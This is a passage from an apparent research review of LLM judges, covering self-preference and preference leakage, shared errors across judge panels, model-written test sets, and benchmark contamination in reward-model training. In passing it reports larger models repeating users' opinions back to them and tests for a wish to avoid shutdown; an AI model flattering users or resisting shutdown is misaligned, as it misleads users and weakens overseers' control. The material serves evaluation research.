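Comparing the first column with the last isolates the judge's effect, because the answers stay the same. Qwen and Yi both score 7.6 points higher with their own judge, and the average increase across all four families is 6.7 points. Comparing the first two columns would instead suggest a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but that comparison is distorted by answer quality, since Qwen wrote the best answers of the four families and Yi the worst. For scale, neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, are typically about one point apart.

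Judges' preference for related models' answers did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for blind human judgements of the same answers. That control was noisy, since the two annotators agreed on only 66.5% of items. Each word fragment in a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to the judges as in an unrelated model's, and adjusting for predictability reduced the preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because predictable text may also be better.

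The 6.7 points could be an underestimate. In 55.4% of comparisons, the winner changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. They counted these comparisons as draws, which removes any family preference in them from the result.

Not every study finds a bias after such corrections. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated their own and one another's selections. The gap between the two sets of ratings disappeared after controls for quality and for two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad ones. A raw self-preference figure is therefore weak evidence of bias, though a real family effect of several points seems likely for at least some judges.

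### A judge and its student

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge's favouritism extends to models trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers then trained two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers using supervised fine-tuning. They chose versions without instruction training so that habits learned from an earlier teacher would not affect the results. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against each other on two public sets of prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

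To measure leakage, they compared two judges' verdicts on the same pair of students. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to student i, where student i learned from judge i. The first step is to average the two judges' win rates for that student:

A(i) = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] / 2

The second is to calculate how far the student's own judge is above that average, as a share of it:

excess(i) = [W(i, i) − A(i)] / A(i)

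The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and each excess is 10/50, so the score is 20%. A score of zero means the two judges agree.

In one of the actual contests, each judge preferred its own student. GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. Gemini gave its own student the other 63.2%, while GPT-4o gave it 44.9%. GPT-4o's rate for its own student is 19.9% above the two judges' average for that student, and Gemini's is 16.9% above the average for its own. The score is the mean of these two figures, 18.4%.

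When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

score = g / [4a(1 − a)]

where g is the gap between the judges' win rates for one student and a is that student's average win rate. In a close contest the denominator is almost 1, so the score is roughly the gap in percentage points. In a lopsided one it is much smaller. If a student wins 90% of the time on average, a gap of 10 points gives a score of 28%. Scores are therefore hard to compare between pairs of students that differ a lot in strength.

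These are the scores averaged over the two sets of prompts:

| Generators, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with high scores include Gemini, and the pair without it shows almost no effect. Leakage evidently depends on which two models are involved, and using one model to write the data and judge the result does not always produce a measurable gap. The scores also vary with the wording of the judging prompt. When Li and colleagues reworded it, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval.

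### How close the relation has to be

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between generator and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation | What changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Nothing: each generator judged | 23.6% |
| Inherited, same prompts | The generators' students wrote the answers for a new student | 19.3% |
| Inherited, different prompts | As above, with new prompts | 22.3% |
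| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged | 2.8% |

The inherited cases matter most for substitute datasets. A researcher might use an open model to avoid generating data with GPT-4o, without noticing that the open model was trained on GPT-4o's answers. In this experiment, the preference remained almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model.

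The low figure for different series could reflect the more distant relation between the models or noisier judging, and the experiment can't separate the two. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker models and probably less consistent judges. Inconsistency pushes win rates towards 50%, which shrinks the gap between judges whether or not they are biased.

The training method made as much difference as the relation:

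| Method | What the generators supplied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The answers that the student imitated | 23.6% |
| DPO | Preferences between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | Four sample answers | −2.7% |

Before DPO, the students went through SFT on data that Li and colleagues describe as human-written. The 5.2% therefore measures only what the students picked up from the generators' preferences. It doesn't apply to a pipeline like Banerjee and colleagues', which runs SFT on synthetic answers before DPO, because there the student also learns to imitate the generator.

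The researchers replaced part of the synthetic data with human-written answers or with answers from many other models. The leakage score fell as they replaced more of the data, but they found no threshold at which leakage disappeared. Small students showed more leakage than large ones from the same family, perhaps because a small model learns a teacher's formatting more easily than the substance of its answers.

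### What the judge is responding to

Leakage does not seem to depend on judges recognising their students' answers. When asked whether an answer came from its own student, each judge was right between 41% and 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. A small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the students' writing did differ in regular ways. Those differences affected the judges' verdicts even though the judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers. A judge answering "no" when asked whether its student wrote an answer is therefore no evidence against leakage.

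To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Without the original style | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Without the original format | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
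| Without the original wording | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini and cut it by about a quarter for Llama and Gemini. Wording also mattered for the first pair, but hardly at all for the second. Some of the reduction may come from the rewriting itself, because passing all the answers through one model makes them more alike whatever it tries to remove. A control in which Qwen rewrote the answers freely would have shown how much.

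Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming. This fits the finding about style, since a judge that can check an answer relies less on other cues. The effect is therefore strongest on the open-ended prompts that make up most preference datasets.

### A gap between judges doesn't show who is right

Like Awuni and colleagues' corrected measure, the leakage score keeps the student fixed and changes the judge, so a student's quality can't produce a high score by itself. But it contains no human judgement. In the contest with a score of 18.4%, Gemini gave its own student a win rate of 63.2%, and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%. The score would be the same whether people preferred Gemini's student 63% of the time or half the time. In the first case, Gemini would be accurate and all the error would be GPT-4o's. In the second,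 both judges would be wrong, Gemini by more.

A leakage score near zero is just as ambiguous. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may both be fair, or they may share a bias that inflates the same student's scores equally. For example, if both judges rewarded long answers equally, the leakage score would be zero even if people didn't value the extra length.

Li and colleagues also had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against the annotators' majority votes, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. A win rate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about five percentage points, so this order is only suggestive. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, which GPT-4 judged, three Vicuna models trained on ChatGPT conversations ranked on average 1.33 places higher than on a leaderboard based on human votes. With only three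 models, the difference could easily have another cause.

A better measure uses pairs that people have already judged. Li and colleagues define error bias as the difference between two error rates:

error bias = P(judge picks the student | people pick the other) − P(judge picks the other | people pick the student)

If a judge wrongly favours the student in 30% of the cases the student should lose, and wrongly rejects it in 12% of the cases it should win, its error bias is 18 points. The error bias is zero when the judge makes both mistakes at the same rate, even if that rate is high.

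Error bias was 17.8 points when GPT-4 judged student models related to it, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Telling the judge to be impartial (18.3) or paraphrasing the answers (18.7) did not reduce it. Having the judge reason step by step lowered the bias to 15.6, while subtracting one overall estimate of it raised it to 20.7. Contextual calibration, which uses separate estimates of the bias drawn from similar held-out cases, reduced it to 7.3.

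This is the paper's best evidence that leakage moves verdicts away from human ones, but one detail of the setup is unclear. The main text requires only that one of the two answers come from a related student, while according to the appendix, GPT-4 itself wrote the other. If the appendix is right, the figure mixes two relationships. The only correction that worked well needed extra held-out cases, so it depends on having human labels or something as good.

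### Unrelated judges with the same blind spots

The benefit of replacing the judge with one from another company depends on whether the new judge makes different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement between models with CAPA, a version of Cohen's kappa. CAPA corrects for the agreement expected by chance if two models had their actual accuracies but erred independently. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so their chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 80% of questions, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of their single choices.

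The researchers had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

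Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This matters because researchers usually pick the strongest available models both to write the data and to judge the result. The evidence is correlational, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse.

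Company names don't reliably show which models are similar. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, averaging their votes reduces random error only as much as this many independent votes would:

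k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The result was similar for the preference judgements in RewardBench.

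A panel doesn't always beat its best member. Kohli's panel roughly tied with the best judge on one dataset and lost to it on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels online shopping data, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every member, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. A researcher without human labels can't tell which judge is best, so a panel may still be the safer choice.

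Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why mixing families can disappoint. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

In their tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two judges that each accept 25% of false claims, that would reduce the share both accept from 13.0% to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one judge with a model from the same family that accepts 20% would have about the same effect, reducing the share to 11.2%. The researchers also measured the share directly, using two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. By one method, the share of false claims both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within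 families to 8.9% across them. By the other, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. If two models both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", both must be wrong about one of the statements. Similarly, if two preference judges always pick the first answer, they contradict themselves when the order is swapped. Swapping the order doesn't expose a shared habit of picking the longer answer, because both judges still choose the same one, and their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation.

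Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, suggest measuring models' independence directly. They count how often two models fail the same questions, subtract the shared failures expected from the questions' difficulty, and give easy questions more weight, because two capable models rarely fail an easy question together by chance. Among 18 models, those that shared more failures also more often approved each other's wrong answers when acting as judges (correlation about 0.5). Giving less weight to judges that resembled the model under test, or one another, raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a plain majority vote.

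All these studies, except part of Kohli's, use questions with right answers. Preferences have no answer key, so researchers can't count the errors that models share without asking people.

### Keeping the labeller and the judge apart

In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) used separate judges to train and evaluate models that ranked children's stories by how well each fitted a given culture. One judge supplied all the training scores. A second, from a different model family, scored only the final results, and the team didn't use it to choose settings, adjust prompts or decide when to stop training. A developer can easily break this separation by training ten student models and keeping the one that the final judge scores highest, because that selection makes the judge part of the training process.

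Using strictly separate model families for labelling and evaluation prevents the labeller's preferences from directly influencing the final score. It doesn't protect against a preference that both families share. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving a model family for evaluation, but warns that overlapping training text may preserve the bias.

It is hard to fully separate the models that write the data from those that judge the result. In Banerjee and colleagues' budget study, the main judge came from OpenAI, and the generator had learned from some OpenAI answers. The second judge and the labeller were both Qwen models. Li and colleagues' results for different series suggest that such distant links matter little, but they measured only one case. Researchers can expose these links by tracing each model back through its known teachers and reporting each judge's win rate separately,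 since an average would hide disagreement between judges.

### The case for using one model twice

Sometimes the same model should both write the data and judge the result. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can adapt to people with different values. Its 1,586 personas are invented Americans based on census data, with ages, jobs, personalities and quirks. Its 3,868 prompts, mostly on controversial subjects, come from PRISM. GPT-4 answered each prompt without knowing who was asking, then rewrote the answer to suit one persona. The rewrite became the chosen answer and the first version the rejected one. GPT-4 also played the persona to judge the models under test.

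The team chose this deliberately, to evaluate models "under the same preference distribution" that produced the data. PRISM's participants can't return every time someone has a new method to test, whereas a simulated persona is always available. A stronger argument is that if GPT-4 defined a persona's preferences and Gemini judged the result, a low score could mean either that the method failed to learn those preferences or that Gemini's version of the persona was different. Only the original judge's scores can show whether the trained model learned the standard it was given. Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model rest on the same reasoning.

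The benchmark measures this kind of learning, since models that received no information about the persona met its standard only about 5% of the time. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the persona relevant to the question.

When GPT-4 both writes the data and judges it, the result is weak evidence about real people. GPT-4, playing a persona, preferred its own rewrite 96% of the time, which shows that the model is consistent with itself. Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 people, each of whom imitated one of 20 personas on ten questions. GPT-4's agreement with them was good, with kappas mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. But the participants, like GPT-4, were acting out a written description, so their answers can show that GPT-4 reads the description as other readers do, though not that a real 60-year-old farmer with those opinions would choose the same answer. Kirk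 and colleagues' simulated PRISM participants often picked a different favourite from the real ones.

Using one model to write the data and judge the result is therefore legitimate when the claim is about learning a given standard, because the judge's quirks are part of that standard. For example, a researcher can test whether a student model has learned a written constitution, or how many labels a method needs to reproduce a judge's choices on new prompts.

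The claim that people prefer the student assumes that the judge agrees with people about the student's answers. This has to be checked on answers the student gives after training. An earlier check isn't enough, because training pushes the student towards whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

Even when every student learns from the same generator, the bonus from a related judge depends on the training method. In a close contest reported by Li and colleagues, a student's score from its own judge was about 12 points above the two judges' average after SFT, but less than 3 points above it after DPO on preferences alone. A same-source judge could therefore make SFT look better than DPO when people would prefer DPO.

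Using a judge related to the synthetic data's generator is least defensible when comparing synthetic with human data. Only the student model trained on synthetic data can score higher because of the relation, so none of that bonus cancels out in the comparison.

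## How are evaluation sets generated, and how do test items leak into training data?

Changing the judge model cannot fix a test that has wrong labels or contains questions the student model saw in training. Both problems can arise when a language model writes the test or the training prompts.

### Model-written evaluations

In December 2022, Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* how to use models to write tests on a large scale for traits such as agreeableness, political views and the wish to avoid being shut down. For each trait, they asked a model for statements that a person with the trait would make and others that the person would reject. They labelled each statement according to the request that produced it. They then used a preference model to estimate how likely each label was to be right, and kept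 the statements with the highest estimates. They tested a model by asking whether it would say each statement.

The team generated 154 datasets using this method and more elaborate ones. Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more often than with those in comparable human-written datasets. The tests also led to new findings, including that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them.

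High agreement with the labels shows that individual items make sense, but not that together they cover the trait. A hundred rewordings of one statement about sharing food could all have correct labels and still make a poor test of agreeableness.

### Building pairs with a known better answer

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) use a similar idea to test judges that score AI agents handling customer-service requests, such as rebooking a flight. A good judge should give the better of two conversations the higher score. Paying people to decide which is better would be expensive, so Chang and colleagues decide which conversation should be better before either exists.

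The program starts with a task and one of three criteria: friendliness, clarity, or whether the agent solved the customer's problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b writes instructions for an agent to do badly, acceptably or well on that criterion. Instructions to do badly on friendliness, for example, might call for cold, curt replies. The program picks two of the three levels, and the same agent model attempts the task once under each level's instructions while another model plays the customer. The conversation from the higher level becomes the preferred one.

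Agents sometimes ignore such instructions, or follow them without visible effect. To catch these cases, two judges compare the conversations without seeing the instructions, first Nvidia's Nemotron Lightning 3.5 and then gpt-oss-120b. If either prefers the wrong conversation, the program discards the pair and tries again, up to twice. This produced 1,000 pairs from 1,125 combinations of task and criterion, for $23.63.

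Six people checked 150 pairs from the first attempts, with three people voting on each pair. All six were employees or interns at the researchers' company.

| Pairs | Number | Label matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs checked | 150 | 73.3% |
| Kept by Nemotron | 114 | 84.2% |
| Kept by both judges | 104 | 84.6% |
| Removed by Nemotron | 36 | 38.9% |
| Removed by gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 80.0% |

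Nearly all of the improvement came from Nemotron. Together, the judges removed 24 of the 40 incorrectly labelled pairs, but also 22 of the 110 correctly labelled ones. Eight of the ten pairs that gpt-oss-120b removed were correctly labelled, so the second check seems to have achieved very little.

These figures cover only first attempts. Another 230 of the 1,000 pairs come from retries on combinations where the program had already failed, and their labels may be less accurate.

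The problem-solving labels can also be checked without people or judges, because the simulated environment records whether the agent completed its task. Of the 329 pairs for this criterion, the conversation labelled as better had the higher task score in 49 and the lower score in nine. The other 271 pairs were tied, so this check supports the labels but leaves most of them untested.

### What a filter of judges may remove

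Some of the discarded pairs were labelled correctly but misjudged by the judge, and a test of judges needs pairs like these. If Nemotron always preferred the longer conversation, for example, the filter would remove every pair in which the shorter one was better, and other judges with the same bias would score well on the remaining pairs.

Only 52% of the clarity pairs in the human sample passed both judges, compared with 84% of the friendliness pairs. Many of the rejected clarity pairs were probably mislabelled, since filtering raised label accuracy for clarity from 62% to 81%. Retries made up most of the shortfall in the full dataset, but only with pairs whose labels both judges agreed with.

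Chang and colleagues give evidence that filtering did not make the pairs much easier. Annotators rated their confidence in each choice from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain), and the average rose only from 1.49 to 1.51 after filtering. Confidence was the same on the pairs that Nemotron removed as on those it kept. The ten pairs that gpt-oss-120b removed averaged 1.30, which may mean they were harder, but ten is too few to tell. The researchers estimate that the study could not have detected differences smaller than about 0.20.

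Annotators' confidence shows how hard the pairs are for people, but the filter is most likely to remove pairs that are easy for people and hard for models. It is therefore more reassuring that the finished test still separates models, with scores across 25 judges ranging from 36.8% for Qwen3 4B to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5.

Much of that range comes from ties, however. Each judge scored the two conversations separately, and equal scores counted as a wrong answer. Qwen3 4B gave equal scores to 56.9% of the pairs. On the others it was right about 85% of the time, against 89% for Claude Opus 5, although the pairs it scored differently were probably easier. Nemotron had agreed with every label in the final dataset when it compared conversations side by side, yet it scored only 62.4% when it rated them one at a time. A judge may therefore score low on this test because it grades too coarsely rather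 than because it prefers the wrong conversation.

Label errors also make the top scores harder to interpret. If about 15% of the labels contradict the human majority, a judge that always sided with the majority would score about 85%, as Claude Opus 5 did. Some of those contradictions may be human errors, since the annotators were unanimous on only 51% of the pairs they checked. Either way, small differences between the best judges are weak evidence of which one agrees most with people.

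### More human review

Two other evaluation sets from 2026 rely more on people. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) tested the advice chatbots give on everyday dilemmas. A model turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,480 scenarios, each with two possible actions. Three people reviewed every scenario, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed that it was a genuine dilemma and that the two actions clearly pointed in opposite directions on the trait being tested. That left 2,262 scenarios. Ten more people then chose an action in each.

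The model wrote the questions and people answered them. The reviewers did not have to agree on which action was better, so the dataset records a six-to-four split when a scenario divides people that way, whereas every pair in PADMÉ has a single correct answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues needed those splits for one of their main findings, that a model's repeated answers to dilemmas that divided people evenly still agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on average.

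REFLECT, a test of judges for research agents, is closer to PADMÉ. According to Chang and colleagues, it inserts known kinds of failure into records of an agent's work and has human experts validate the results. An expert can keep an example that every available judge would get wrong, which a filter made of judges cannot do. But experts are needed again whenever the test changes, while PADMÉ can produce a new dataset for about $24.

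### Test prompts that nobody copied

Even a test with accurate labels loses its value if models train on its contents. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone copying the test.

In September 2024, Skywork AI released a dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, and its reward models reached the top of RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, then found test prompts in the training data and published the matches in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. He traced the problem to a Magpie dataset that Skywork had mixed in. Lambert had not expected contamination there, because Llama 3.1 405B had written the dataset's prompts with no examples to copy from.

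To find matches, the script splits each prompt into overlapping sequences of 7 to 13 words. It then counts the sequences that each RewardBench prompt shares with each training prompt. One shared sequence of seven words is enough for a match. Adding up all seven sequence lengths, an unbroken stretch of m shared words, where m is at least 12, gives a score of

(m − 6) + (m − 7) + … + (m − 12) = 7m − 63

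Lambert's three examples scored 2,128, 350 and 294, the scores that unbroken matches of 313, 59 and 51 words would give. The longest is a prompt proposing a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality, and two writers would not produce the same 313 words by chance.

| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 233 |
| Programming | 297 (Rust 53; JavaScript, Java, Python and Go 50 each; C++ 44) |
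| Refusing dangerous or offensive requests | 63 (32 and 31) |
| LLMBar, on following instructions | 36 |
| AlpacaEval | 32 |
| MT-Bench | 10 |
| XSTest, requests a model should refuse | 2 |

The 673 matches would be about 23% of RewardBench's 2,985 items, but this probably overstates the problem. The script searches six parts of the Skywork data, not only the Magpie ones, and counts a test prompt once for each part that contains a match. Seven shared words may also just be a stock phrase. The similar counts for the six programming languages probably come from about fifty problems, because RewardBench includes the same problems in each language.

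Lambert thinks it likely that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on some of these prompts, but adds that tracing each one would take more work. If so, the model had memorised them and reproduced them when asked to write a user's request. Some of the overlap may instead have arisen because LLMBar took a number of its prompts from popular training sets such as Alpaca, so a model could have learned them without being trained on the benchmark itself.

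Lambert released the list of overlapping prompts and a cleaned copy of the dataset, without the pairs that shared seven or more consecutive words with RewardBench. The leaderboard now flags models known to have been trained on the original dataset. Skywork also released its own cleaned version, v0.2.

The leak doesn't seem to have raised scores much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.5% on RewardBench before the cleaning and 93.1% afterwards, while its 27-billion-parameter model went from 93.8% to 94.3%. One possible reason is that the script compared only prompts, so the training pairs may have had different answers from the test. Training on a test prompt helps a model much less if the correct label isn't included.

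### Skywork's 40 million pairs

Skywork collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for its next reward models. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by models. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model.

Skywork's solution was to have people check a small share of the pairs and use their decisions to guide the labelling of the rest. The annotators followed written rules and could consult search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, tested it on the human-checked pairs, and looked for unchecked pairs similar to those it found difficult. The number retrieved for each human-checked pair was

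8 if the reward model chose wrongly, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if it chose correctly

where p is the probability it gave to the correct choice. A pair that the model got right with 90% confidence therefore led to one new pair, and a pair it got wrong led to eight. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs.

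No human reviewed the remaining pairs. Two reward models, the best so far and one trained only on human-reviewed pairs, checked the existing labels, and language models resolved many of the disagreements. This process kept 26 million pairs for training and discarded 14 million.

Liu and colleagues put the number of fully human-checked pairs at fewer than 500,000. It may have been closer to 100,000, because the team made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. Even so, after eight rounds, reward models trained on the filtered data averaged 79.0 on the benchmarks with human guidance and 74.2 without it.

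The table compares two Skywork reward models with INF-ORM, which has the best average of the earlier open reward models. INF-ORM has 70 billion parameters, and each Skywork model has 8 billion. The "40M" model was trained on the 26 million pairs plus the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

| Benchmark | INF-ORM 70B | Skywork V2 8B | Skywork V2 8B-40M |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
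| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE Preference | 64.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.4 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 73.8 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

The notes in SkyworkAI's *Skywork-Reward-V2* code repository describe the 40M model as experimental and recommend it only for research or other non-production use.

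### An instruction that should not matter

In July 2025, Zhilin Wang questioned in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* whether such large gains on all seven benchmarks were plausible. Some of the benchmarks are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03 between scores on PPE Preference and RewardBench 2. The JudgeBench result was the most surprising, because the benchmark contains hard reasoning problems and Skywork's models score answers without working through them. Wang is the first author of HelpSteer3 and has worked on competing reward models at Nvidia, but anybody can repeat the test Wang devised.

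The knowledge section of JudgeBench has 154 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, so K becomes KKKKK. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still included its chosen letter once, so a reward model that recognised correct answers should have scored about the same as before.

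| Skywork reward model | Original | Without the five letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, V2-40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, V2 | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B, V2 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 points |

All five models got worse, so the repeated letters probably make answers a little easier to score for any model. But the model trained on 40 million pairs lost more than twice as much as the others. It also fell below the model trained on 26 million, which suggests that the extra 14 million pairs had helped mostly with this format.

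On a test of 154 questions, a drop of 13.6 points is a net loss of 21 questions, and a drop of 4.6 points is a net loss of seven. If the two models' losses were independent, the gap between them would be at most 2.6 standard errors, and less if some questions changed from wrong to right. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but a single test of this size cannot rule it out.

Wang's result suggests that the 40M model overfitted to this part of JudgeBench. Wang claims only that contamination is possible, and the result does not prove it. The model could have learned to rely on the repeated letters by training on other questions with the same instruction, without seeing any JudgeBench items. Skywork may also have selected data that happened to suit the benchmarks, or the training may have brought out knowledge already in Llama 3.1. When both were trained on the same 26 million pairs,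 the Llama model averaged 6.5 points more than the newer Qwen3 model of the same size.

### Skywork's checks and the missing data

An appendix to the Skywork paper comes closest to a reply. Liu and colleagues used Lambert's script to remove every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and answers for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words and had a Qwen3 model review the matches. The review found no real contamination. They must have run this wider search after publishing the paper in early July 2025, because the Qwen3 version they used came out late that month.

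These checks make large-scale copying unlikely, but they don't explain Wang's result. Word matching misses paraphrased questions and, as Wang points out, can miss a multiple-choice question with its options in a different order. About 23% of the matches in the 13-word search were false alarms, meaning common phrases that did not indicate a leak. The five-letter instruction is more than 13 words long, so a training prompt that shared only this instruction with JudgeBench would have triggered a match. If reviewers treated such prompts as false alarms and put them back, the 40M model could have learned the format from data that passed every check. This is speculation, but it would reconcile Wang's test with Skywork's.

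Wang also objected that the paper did not show whether the reward models were useful for training. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the version presented at ICLR in 2026, reports that a Llama 3.1 8B student trained with the main V2 reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained with Skywork's best earlier reward model. The V2 model also matched people's choices on 81.2% of a private test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Both results support the model trained on 26 million pairs, but Liu and colleagues did not report either test for the 40M model.

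RewardBench 2 is built around new human prompts and came out in June 2025, only a month before Skywork's V2 models, so its items had little time to leak into their training data. The main V2 model beat INF-ORM by 7.6 points on this test, so much of the improvement is probably real. Its average lead on the five tests other than the two RewardBenches was 15 points. The smaller lead on RewardBench 2 could reflect some overfitting to the older tests, but RewardBench 2 also measures different skills.

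Searching the training data would answer more of these questions, but Skywork has kept it private. Wang wrote in 2025 that the company had no plans to release it. Two readers asked about a release on the Hugging Face page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and no reply appears there. SkyworkAI's repository lists the eight reward models but no dataset. The pairs came from public sources, but outsiders can't see which pairs Skywork selected or their new labels, just as they can't see the comparisons used to train ChatGPT.

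Wang argues that this puts open developers at a disadvantage, because anyone can search their data for test items, while a company that releases only its models avoids this scrutiny. Wang's proposals include having leaderboards state whether each model's training data are public and keeping some test sets private. Private test sets prevent most leaks, but outsiders have to trust the organisation running the test.

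A researcher can also generate a new test for each study, so that developers can't train on it in advance. This is affordable at PADMÉ's prices. But a generator can reproduce prompts it has memorised, as Llama 3.1 405B apparently did, and the models being tested may have trained on the same prompts. Researchers therefore need to search a new test for overlap, as they would a training set.

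## How far can a small human-labelled sample correct the results?

Changing the judge or cleaning the test can't remove errors that all the available models share. A researcher can measure those errors with a few hundred human labels, then subtract them from a judge's verdicts on thousands of items. The corrected win rate is right on average even if the judge is biased, but for preference data this method usually reduces the number of human labels needed only modestly.

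### Why correct a judge that mostly agrees with people?

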